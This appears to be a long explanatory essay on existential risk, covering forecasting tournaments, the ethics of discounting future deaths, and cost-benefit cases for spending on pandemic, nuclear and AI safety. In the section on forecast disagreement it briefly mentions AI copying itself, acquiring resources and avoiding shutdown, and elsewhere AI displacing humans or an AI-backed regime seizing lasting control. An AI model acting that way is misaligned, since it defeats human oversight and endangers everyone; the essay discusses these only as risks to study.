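In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about several periods separately, so that nobody had to assume a constant rate. Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions) and 89 experts made predictions between June and October 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in population to below 5,000.

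*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives forecasts of the risk from all causes by 2100. The median expert put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the risk of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

The superforecasters expected the yearly danger from AI to rise after 2030. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100, which averages about 0.001% a year until 2030 and 0.03% a year for the rest of the century, some 25 times as much. For both 2050 and 2100, they thought AI roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, and nuclear weapons roughly ten times as likely as natural events. They also treated AI partly as a transition risk, since their 0.38% estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled if AGI or similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070.

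The forecasters finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these numbers reflect what people believed then. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute later scored 38 shorter-range questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It did not collect new risk forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, which gives little reason to prefer either group's view of 2100.

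### A dispute partly about dates

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this "adversarial collaboration" in detail, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

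The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. There were only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so the results show how two schools of thought differ and don't represent expert opinion in general.

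At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, down from 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%, up from 0.10%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the world's population below one million or its yearly economic output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over a large and productive population would not have counted, so these figures are not directly comparable with Ord's 10%.

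Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years. Besides extinction, these included AI halving the population or reducing average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, but the two groups placed the danger in different centuries, as the next table shows. The yearly rates come from applying the constant-risk formula to each period, assuming humanity has avoided these harms before the period begins.

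| Period | Concerned group | Implied yearly rate | Sceptics | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 0.56% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 0.05% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 0.002% | 20% | 0.03% |
| None of these harms by 3023 | 60% | | 70% | |

The rates are rough, because medians from separate questions need not add up to 100% (the sceptics' add up to 110%). Even so, the two groups expected very different patterns. The concerned group expected something like a transition risk, with most of the danger in this century and very little for those who get through it. The sceptics expected the danger to last longer and to be slightly greater in the next century than in this one.

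The participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some participants pointed out that such a change need not be bad.

The groups agreed surprisingly well about the technology. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But the sceptics doubted that this ability would quickly turn into power. They thought some important tasks would keep needing people, capable robots would take longer to develop than capable software, and businesses would be slow to adopt both. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. One sceptic said they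 would see the risk quite differently if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

Part of the dispute is therefore about timing, but the figures don't show that the two groups agree about the danger and differ only over its date, because the wide and narrow gaps concern different outcomes. By 2100, the groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than 160 for existential catastrophe, but by less than five for the wider set of harms. Extending the period to a thousand years reduces the second factor to about 1.3. Measured in ratios, then, most of the narrowing comes from counting milder disasters. In percentage points, counting milder disasters widens the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period then narrows it to 10. Neither calculation shows how far the groups would still disagree about extinction alone over a thousand years.

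The groups also disagreed on questions that had little to do with dates, such as how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very capable system, and how well society would respond to warning signs. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

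Neither side expected the next few years to settle much. One of the most useful questions for bringing them together, among those with answers due by 2030, was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap, on average, between a typical pair of opponents. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance and would have raised their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it occurred. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would have lowered their estimate from 25% to about 23% if it had not occurred by the end of 2030.

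## Whether a nearer disaster deserves more weight

People who agree on when a catastrophe is likely and how many it would kill can still disagree about how much the date matters. One person may count deaths in 2036 and 2226 equally, while another may give more weight to the earlier death, either simply because it is earlier or for a related reason, such as the victim being alive today.

Public arguments about AI seldom reach this disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about cause and effect. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, reached opposite conclusions, although both regarded human extinction as unacceptable. But across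 all the interviews, speakers left about 43% of their value judgements unstated, a higher share than for any other kind of premise, so an assumption about timing could easily go unnoticed.

### Pure time preference

Economists compare costs and benefits at different dates by means of a discount rate. The social discount rate is the lowest risk-free return that a public project must earn to be worth paying for out of today's consumption. The usual formula comes from the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

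*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption. The elasticity *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if *η* is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. Pure time preference, *δ*, gives a benefit or harm less weight only because it comes later. With growth of 2% a year, an *η* of 1.5 and a *δ* of 1%, the discount rate is 4%.

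Three of those four percentage points come from growth and involve no bias against later people. Someone who cared equally about everyone would still rather give a pound to the poorer of two people, and the formula assumes that later people will be richer. If civilisation collapsed and consumption fell by 2% a year, *ηg* would be −3%, and grain stored for the survivors could be worth more than the same grain eaten today. The formula is also meant for small changes to an economy that continues, whereas extinction ends the economy.

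That leaves *δ* as the only term that makes nearness matter in itself. If *δ* is 1% a year, a harm *t* years away is weighted by 1/1.01^*t*, or about 0.91 after 10 years, 0.37 after 100 and 0.007 after 500. Even a small *δ* therefore defeats the argument from the long-term future. At a 1% rate, a billion years of humanity at its present size and standard of living would be worth only about as much as one undiscounted century.

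William Nordhaus, an economist who models climate policy, used a *δ* of 1.5%. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1%. A harm a century away has a weight of 0.23 at Nordhaus's rate and 0.90 at Stern's. In *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen attributes their dispute over how fast to cut emissions mainly to such differences in discounting.

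Most moral philosophers who have considered the question think *δ* should be zero. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial standpoint, when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey (1928) called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "weakness of the imagination". Both were broadly utilitarian, but John Rawls, a prominent critic of utilitarianism, agreed. Simon Caney, who also rejects utilitarianism, argues that when people live does not affect how deserving they are or how pressing their needs are.

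Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argue against discounting future deaths by asking the reader to imagine dying of cancer at twenty-one because Cleopatra once wanted a second dessert. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death in her time would outweigh more than 700 million deaths today. Few people would accept that as a reason to let her have the dessert, but discounting from the present treats people 2,000 years from now in the same way.

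Ramsey was less strict in private. In an after-dinner talk to a Cambridge society, he said that everything would eventually die as the world cooled, but that at compound discount this had almost no present value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and the proper rate for public policy in the paper.

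The case for discounting is somewhat stronger within a life than across generations. Suppose a woman would rather have a holiday this year than a better one in ten years. Her impatience may be irrational, but so may her devotion to a basketball team, and a utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences would have to respect both. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) accepts this defence of time preference but denies that it extends to later generations. The woman is choosing between two times in her own life, whereas when a government weighs her welfare against that of someone in 2226, nobody experiences both outcomes and prefers the earlier one.

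Parfit (1981), in *An attack on the social discount rate*, also argued that a discount rate can't be justified by things that tend to increase with time, such as uncertainty, wealth and the weakness of personal ties, because none of them grows by a fixed percentage every year. We should discount a doubtful forecast because it is doubtful, not because it is distant, since some distant events, such as eclipses, are more certain than next month's weather.

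### Special concern for nearer generations

The best defence of a positive *δ* starts from personal ties. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, complained that the review had ignored "agent-relative" ethics, in which a person's reasons depend partly on relationships. They traced the idea to David Hume and thought it close to what most people believe. Stern later called it the only ethical argument for a positive *δ* with any traction.

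Mogensen calls his version "discounting for kinship". Most people think it is acceptable for parents to care more about their own children than about strangers, and somewhat less about grandchildren than about children. The next generation are our children, nephews and nieces, and each later generation is less closely related to us, so we might give each one less weight than the one before. This also answers Caney's objection, since Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower moral status.

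Parfit accepted that special concern might fade over the generations, but not that this fading could justify a standard discount rate. He thought special ties made no difference to how wrong it is to inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. It may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if that one person is your own child.

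Parfit's other, more damaging objection is that kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody, so it can never justify giving our descendants less weight than strangers alive today. A constant discount rate would eventually give them less. Mogensen accepts this and concludes that the rate must decline towards zero. Economists usually avoid declining rates because they lead to plans that a later government would foreseeably reverse. Mogensen replies that later generations are made up of different people with different loyalties, who need not share our priorities.

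Mogensen sets a limit on discounting by considering strangers alive now. A discount rate of 1.5% a year for 500 years would make one of us worth 1,710 of our descendants. To justify that by kinship, we would also have to count one of our own as worth 1,710 living strangers, which seems to him an "excessive degree of clan loyalty". He suggests that a descendant's weight should never fall below about 1/500 of ours. At 1% a year, it would reach that floor after about 625 years, and discounting would then have to stop. The figure is a judgement about how far loyalty may go, and readers with weaker family feeling might choose a higher floor.

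Another difficulty is that most future people will not be descendants of any particular person living now. A Norwegian with no relatives in Bangladesh has no more kinship with Bangladeshis today than with those of 2226. Mogensen therefore moves from individuals to "the world community now", whose children are the whole next generation. He imagines two mothers, strangers to each other, whose two children are drowning alongside an outsider. The mothers can save only two of the three, and only by working together. Neither mother has a reason to prefer the other's child to the outsider, but together they have most reason to save the two children.

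Mogensen thinks this way of reasoning suits problems that need international cooperation, including climate change, dangerous biotechnology and AI. It is the least secure part of his case because, although the mothers can act as a pair, it is doubtful that everyone alive forms a group that can have reasons. He leaves that question open. He also does not use the wider group to avoid the 1/500 floor. Humanity as a whole may have no living strangers, but if we discovered people on another planet, we would have to decide how much they counted, and it is only luck that we have not discovered any.

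The floor greatly affects how much extinction matters. If each of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives counted for only 1/500 of a present life, together they would still count as much as 2 × 10¹³ present lives, about 2,500 times the number of people alive today. Discounting for kinship can favour saving today's children over saving the same number of people in the distant future, but it cannot make that whole future unimportant. Much of this partiality is also optional. Parents may buy their child an expensive present rather than buy a cheap one and donate to charity, but they don't have to.

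### Discounting for the chance of extinction

Even someone who rejects pure time preference should allow for the possibility that later people will not exist. A sea wall built to protect a city in 2226 protects nobody if humans die out in 2100. Sidgwick made an exception for this kind of uncertainty, and the Stern Review set *δ* at 0.1% a year rather than zero to allow for extinction by causes outside the policy under study. If the risk stays constant at that rate, humanity's chance of survival is 99% over the next 10 years, 90% over a century, 82% over 200 years and 61% over 500.

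Discounting future benefits at a fixed rate for the risk of extinction is reasonable for a sea wall, which does not affect that risk. But a programme to prevent extinction would lower it. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity's expected future is about 1,000 years. If a programme permanently halved the risk, the expected future would be about 2,000 years. An analyst who kept discounting at 0.1% would weight every later year by the old chance of survival, and so would leave out the programme's main benefit.

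Stern's allowance is also 87 times the one-in-87,000 bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put on natural extinction. If the allowance is about right, nearly all of it must come from human activities such as building nuclear weapons, and governments can change those.

Discounting a later disaster for the chance that humanity dies out first can also count that chance twice. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance that a disaster will happen in 2226, that figure already includes the chance that humanity will still exist then, so discounting it again would be a mistake. If the forecaster means a 1% chance provided that humanity survives until 2226, a discount is right, but only for other causes of extinction before then.

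### Deaths now and people who never exist

A disaster that killed everyone ten years from now would kill more than seven billion of the people alive today, while one 200 years from now would kill none of them unless medicine greatly lengthens human life. Whether this difference gives the nearer disaster more weight depends on who can be harmed.

Bostrom's calculation rests on what Greaves calls a totalist view, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives and so makes extinction enormously bad at either date. A person-affecting view counts only harm to particular people, so it includes the years lost by those who die but no loss to people who are never conceived.

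Extinction in ten years would therefore be terrible on both views. About extinction in 200 years, person-affecting views differ according to whom they include:

- If only people alive now count, the deaths of everyone in 2226 do not count at all.
- If the view also includes people who will exist whatever we do, surprisingly few of the people of 2226 qualify. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. Mogensen notes that, after a few centuries, there might be nobody who would also have existed under a different policy. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.
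- If everyone who ever actually lives counts, the deaths in 2226 matter as much as deaths today, but the absence of the generations after them does not.

The first two versions imply that we could ignore the violent deaths of eight billion people because of when they will live, which is a strong objection to them. Mogensen thinks it absurd to be indifferent to the welfare of future people merely because our choices affect who they will be. The third version avoids this conclusion but implies that a gradual extinction hardly matters. If people had fewer children until the last generation died of old age around 2226, the only people harmed would be those who grew old with too few younger people to support them.

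This supports Alexander's point that people can oppose extinction in the near future without first settling what they owe the far future. The exceptions include people who put preventing suffering far above adding happiness, and some writers, mentioned by Greaves, who think an early end to humanity would be good on balance because people harm other animals. Even they can accept that extinction harms the people it kills, if they think something else outweighs that harm.

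### Living without successors

People now alive might also lose something if humanity were about to end, even if none of them died early. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that you will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He also considers a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which all humans have become infertile.

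Scheffler expects that in either case many people would lose enthusiasm for much of what they do. A scientist would see little point in starting research on a cancer treatment that might take forty years, and a novelist or a political reformer might feel much the same. But most of us live with the knowledge that we and everyone we love will die, so Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own.

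Even on a person-affecting view, this is a reason to care about generations that do not yet exist, since living people's lives would have less meaning without them. Parfit argued similarly in 1981 that our cultural, scientific and political achievements get some of their present value from the expectation that they will last. Greaves cites Scheffler's later work among arguments that extinction could be enormously bad for reasons other than lost welfare.

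Ramsey disagreed, saying in his after-dinner talk that a blank future does not make the present less valuable. The philosopher Susan Wolf raised a related objection in a reply printed in Scheffler's book. We already know that humanity will end some day, when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable if not before, and few of us find our work pointless for that reason. Wolf asked why an end in fifty years should deprive our lives of meaning if an end in a billion years does not.

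A nearer disaster may deserve more weight partly because it would interrupt more of our projects. Extinction in ten years would cut off the cancer research, while extinction in 200 years would leave time to develop the treatment and use it for generations. Only a few projects, such as founding a university or burying nuclear waste, are clearly planned with a longer future in mind. So Scheffler's argument adds weight to a near extinction and probably much less to a distant one. How much it adds is hard to judge, because it rests on a conjecture about how people would react to knowing that extinction was coming. They might enjoy dinner with friends as much as ever. People also wouldn't lose heart beforehand if the disaster came without warning.

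### Who is best placed to act

A person who counts every death equally may still have good reason to work on the nearer danger, partly because it is easier to foresee. Nobody in 1826 could have planned how to prevent nuclear war, since physicists did not discover the neutron until 1932. Someone who wanted to protect the people of 2026 could have done little except support good schools, sound government and scientific research, and hope these would help with whatever came.

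We may also be the only people who can deal with the nearer danger. People who are already adults will have to prevent a disaster due in ten years, whereas several more generations will have time to work on one due in 200. With growth of 2% a year, people 190 years from now would be about 43 times as rich as we are, and they would know far more.

It can make sense to leave a danger to our successors. Suppose an asteroid will hit the Earth in 200 years. Ignoring the details of its orbit, we could move it aside by the radius of the Earth by changing its speed by about 1 millimetre per second now, compared with 2 centimetres per second if the impact were ten years away. If our successors waited until 50 years before the impact, they would still need a change of only 4 millimetres per second, and they would probably have much better spacecraft. We would be wise to track the asteroid and let them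 deflect it.

Other distant dangers can't be put off in this way. Some of the carbon dioxide a power station emits today will still be in the air in thousands of years, and melting ice sheets may keep raising sea levels long after emissions stop. If an AI-backed regime took lasting control this century and its policies led to extinction in 2226, people in 2200 might see the danger clearly but be unable to do anything about it.

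The argument also assumes that we will have successors and that they will be richer and wiser. Stern's allowance implies an 18% chance that humanity will not last 200 years. Survivors of a collapse might be far poorer than we are, and people who had handed over their institutions to AI systems might be rich but have little power to act.

### Two disasters compared

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. One would remove a 1% chance that everyone dies in 10 years, and the other a 1% chance that everyone dies in 200 years. Either disaster would kill eight billion people. If future lives count, assume Bostrom's cautious total of 10¹⁶, with 100 million births a year until 2226.

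| Way of weighing the disasters | Programme worth more | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| All lives count equally, including those that extinction prevents | Near | About two parts in a million |
| Pure time preference of 1% a year | Near | 6.6 times |
| Stern's allowance of 0.1% a year, if each 1% assumes that humanity has survived until then | Near | 1.2 times |
| Kinship with Mogensen's 1/500 floor, counting deaths only | Near | At most 500 times |
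| The same, counting the lives that extinction prevents | Near | Less than 0.2% |
| Only people alive now count | Near | The distant programme is worth nothing |
| Everyone who ever lives counts, but nobody loses by never existing | Neither | Equal |
| Scheffler's argument, added to any of the above | Near | Depends on how much meaning people would lose |
| Only the ability to help differs | Either | Depends on what successors could do |

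The near disaster prevents 19 billion more lives than the distant one because it happens 190 years earlier. That is more than twice the present population, but only about two millionths of 10¹⁶. A strict longtermist therefore has almost no reason to prefer the near programme because of its date. For someone who counts only the living, the date is the only reason to choose between the two programmes.

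The last row can change the ranking. If people in the 22nd century would deal with the distant danger nine times out of ten without our help, the distant programme loses nine tenths of its value. But suppose nobody could do anything about the danger after 2036, and the government could remove a 10% chance of it by acting now, for the same money. The distant programme would then be worth about one and a half times as much as the near one, even with pure time preference of 1% a year.

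## The case for prevention that counts only people alive now

A government that cares only about its present citizens may still have good reason to spend heavily on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue in their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) that the US government has such a reason. They use the cost-benefit analysis that its agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

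### A price for a 1% chance of dying

Shulman and Thornley start from a 1.85% risk of global catastrophe in the next decade, which they derive from Ord's century estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. The world's population will stay below nine billion until 2035, so each person would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives each person a 1.03% risk of dying in one over the decade. Some Americans will die of other causes first, so the average American's risk is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

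Economists use the value of a statistical life to decide how much a lower risk of death is worth. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their own chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate this value from surveys, from what people pay for smoke alarms and from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

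Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package of measures. Most of the money would go on pandemics, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories and a network that looks for new pathogens in waste water. The rest would go on reducing the danger of nuclear war and on AI safety research and governance. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They expect the package to lower the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans is then

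0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million people × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $650 billion

They round the intermediate figures and get $646 billion. They use the lowest official value of a life and a discount rate of 7% a year, and assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, so the package is worth about $517 billion to them alone.

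Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. If a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, that reduction is worth about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

### How far the result depends on the inputs

The weakest input is the effect of the package. Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 points is a judgement, not derived from evidence about each measure. They ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds that, for all we know, might be ours, and judge that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. At their cautious prices, the package would still break even if it prevented a catastrophe in about one in 1,600 worlds, but at one in 2,000 it would cost more than it was worth.

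Ord raised a further problem when Thornley posted a version of the chapter online. Governments can fund some parts of a package and not others, so each part has to justify its own cost. If the package as a whole only just justifies its cost, some parts probably don't. The table splits the package into parts, using the cautious prices throughout.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years | Fall in the decade's risk needed to cover it |
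|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, as in the 2023 federal budget request | $176 billion | 0.027 points |
| Monitoring water for new pathogens | $122 billion | 0.019 points |
| Enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | 0.0001 points |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | Up to $10 billion | 0.0015 points |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion | 0.0015 points |

AI accounts for more than half of the risk, but work on reducing AI risk receives about 3% of the money. That work would need only a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe to cover its cost.

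The pandemic measures have to achieve much more, and the case for them depends on a disputed number. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* argues that Ord gives too little support for his estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics. If that risk is 3% a century, it is 0.30% a decade, and the measures would have to remove about 15% of it to pay for themselves. If the risk were a tenth as high, even removing all of it would not be enough. Shulman and Thornley have a good reply, which is that smaller pandemics justify the same measures. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad seems to happen about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost.

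The AI estimates are out of date. Ord published his 10% estimate in 2020, and the survey Shulman and Thornley cite, which gave even odds of human-level AI by 2059, dates from 2022. Many current forecasts expect AGI much sooner. If it arrives within ten years, most of the AI risk falls in those years and AI safety work becomes more cost-effective, but the value of the pandemic measures hardly changes.

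The result also depends on which country pays. Ord pointed out that Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States and that its government values a life at about a fifth as much. If Britain paid for the package alone, even the $8 trillion benefit would fall to about $320 billion, which is less than the cost. Thornley answered that several countries could share the cost, as with the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Ord thought such agreements were notoriously hard to reach.

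### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates the best amount to spend on reducing the risk from AI alone, instead of testing a fixed list of measures. He uses COVID-19 as a benchmark. It led Americans to give up economic activity worth about 4% of a year's GDP and, by his rough measure, killed about 0.3% of the people it infected or threatened. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large as the risk from COVID-19.

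In his model, a typical person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*, and chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*, where *c* = *y* − *x*

The first term is the satisfaction from consuming now. *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, *β* discounts it because it comes later, and *δ*(*x*) is the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the period. Spending more on safety means consuming less now but having a better chance of surviving. The best amount to spend is the one at which another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the safety that dollar could buy.

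The risk falls with spending, but only to a limit:

*δ*(*x*) = *δ*₀ × (1 − *φ*) + *δ*₀ × *φ* × *e*^(−*αx*)

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, and *α* measures how effective the money is. As a baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk in ten years' time, half of which money can remove. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives future generations no weight.

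With these numbers, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

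The best amount to spend depends heavily on the size of the risk and on how much of it spending can remove. It falls from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation the size of the present population.

But the 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of a life. GDP per person is about $85,000, so ten years of spending at that rate would cost each person about $134,000. If a life is worth $10 million, lowering a person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000. Jones appears to measure income by the decade but the value of a life in years of consumption, which makes a life ten times too valuable compared with income. In his model, dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. After the correction, his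 baseline risk of 1% would justify no spending, as he now finds for a risk of 0.1%. Spending 8.3% of GDP, which he now finds justified at a risk of 0.5%, would require a risk of 5%.

On Jones's other assumptions, spending would therefore become worthwhile at a risk between 2% and 3%. The case for spending is still serious, because he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. But a 1% risk would no longer justify spending unless money buys more safety than he assumes.

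Under Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum, spread over three dangers, to lower risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The two assumptions differ by a factor of more than twenty, and neither is based on measured results. *The Economics of p(doom)* also supports very large spending on AI safety, and finds that in some cases a typical person would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

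### Why the longtermist argument may ask too much

Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend more on prevention, but they think the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots". On Bostrom's cautious count of 10¹⁶ future lives, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. A government that accepted this could justify almost any sacrifice for a small gain in safety. It could cut pensions, medical care and parks, raise taxes on consumption, and hold back new medicines because the research behind them carried a slight danger. It could also build permanently isolated underground colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it.

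They also argue that cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much. The best measures against existential risk are cheap enough to pass it, and each measure adopted reduces the benefit of the next. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would lower the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the second after the first would lower it by only another 0.25.

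This would not entirely reassure a strict longtermist. If the extra spending removed another 0.01 percentage points of risk, it would save 10¹² lives on Bostrom's count. "Almost as much" fairly describes the reduction in risk, but a strict longtermist would accept the compromise mainly because voters would not agree to more.

Ord rejected the charge of overshooting. He observed that people can value everyone equally, whatever their race or country, without concluding that a government may impose unlimited sacrifices on its citizens for foreigners. Someone who values people equally whenever they live can accept the same kind of limit. Some reasons for preventing extinction don't depend on adding up future lives, such as the thought that we should not be the generation that ends a chain of 10,000 generations. Ord's own proposals are modest. He suggested raising world spending on existential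 risk at least a hundredfold, from less than 0.001% of world output, with 1% as a possible long-term target.

Thornley granted that other longtermist arguments avoid the problem and said that Ord's target seemed good. He and Shulman had meant to criticise the argument that extinction is an overwhelming loss because so many good lives would never happen. He still worried that a government can't use the more moderate arguments to decide when to stop spending. An official who accepts that we owe something to past generations, for example, still doesn't know how much safety a billion dollars must buy before it is worth spending.

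Ord is right that longtermists need not demand extreme sacrifices, but his limits on sacrifice do not set a budget. An official who has to decide between a laboratory inspection scheme and a new motorway barrier needs one, and cost-benefit analysis provides it. This advantage is smaller for AI, where the budget depends so much on a guess about what the money can achieve.

Ord also defended elected leaders who sometimes act on moral grounds before most voters agree. People admire many of them for it, including those who helped to end slavery. Thornley objected to governments going far beyond what present citizens are willing to pay, both as a multiple of that amount and in total, but not to arguing on behalf of future people.

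### What the approach leaves underfunded

The clearest example is a refuge, a large shelter in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Suppose one housed 1,000 Americans who would each otherwise face the 1.03% risk of dying in a global catastrophe this decade. It would save about ten of them in expectation, worth about $37 million at Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuation of a life. A shelter that could feed 1,000 people for years would probably cost far more. A longtermist might still consider it one of the best things a government could buy, because those 1,000 people could be the ancestors of everyone who lived afterwards.

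The approach would also give nuclear war more of the budget than a longtermist would. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that one causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. An analyst who counts present lives would therefore treat nuclear war as half as likely as an AI disaster. A longtermist would focus on the existential risk from nuclear war, which is a hundredth as likely as an AI disaster, and move some of the money to AI and pandemics.

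Shulman and Thornley propose to fund refuges through what they call altruistic willingness to pay, the amount citizens would give for the sake of their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice has counted such motives before, when it noted that a rule on access to public buildings would be worth its cost if people who did not use wheelchairs valued it at pennies each. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it.

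Longtermists could raise that amount by persuading people. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But answering a survey costs nothing, so these results do not show that anyone would pay the $5.

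### Whether anyone needs the longtermist premise

If the lives of people alive now already justify most of the spending, longtermism may be an unnecessary complication, as Alexander argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He wanted people to debate whether AI is likely to kill them soon rather than whether anyone can predict our effects on the distant future.

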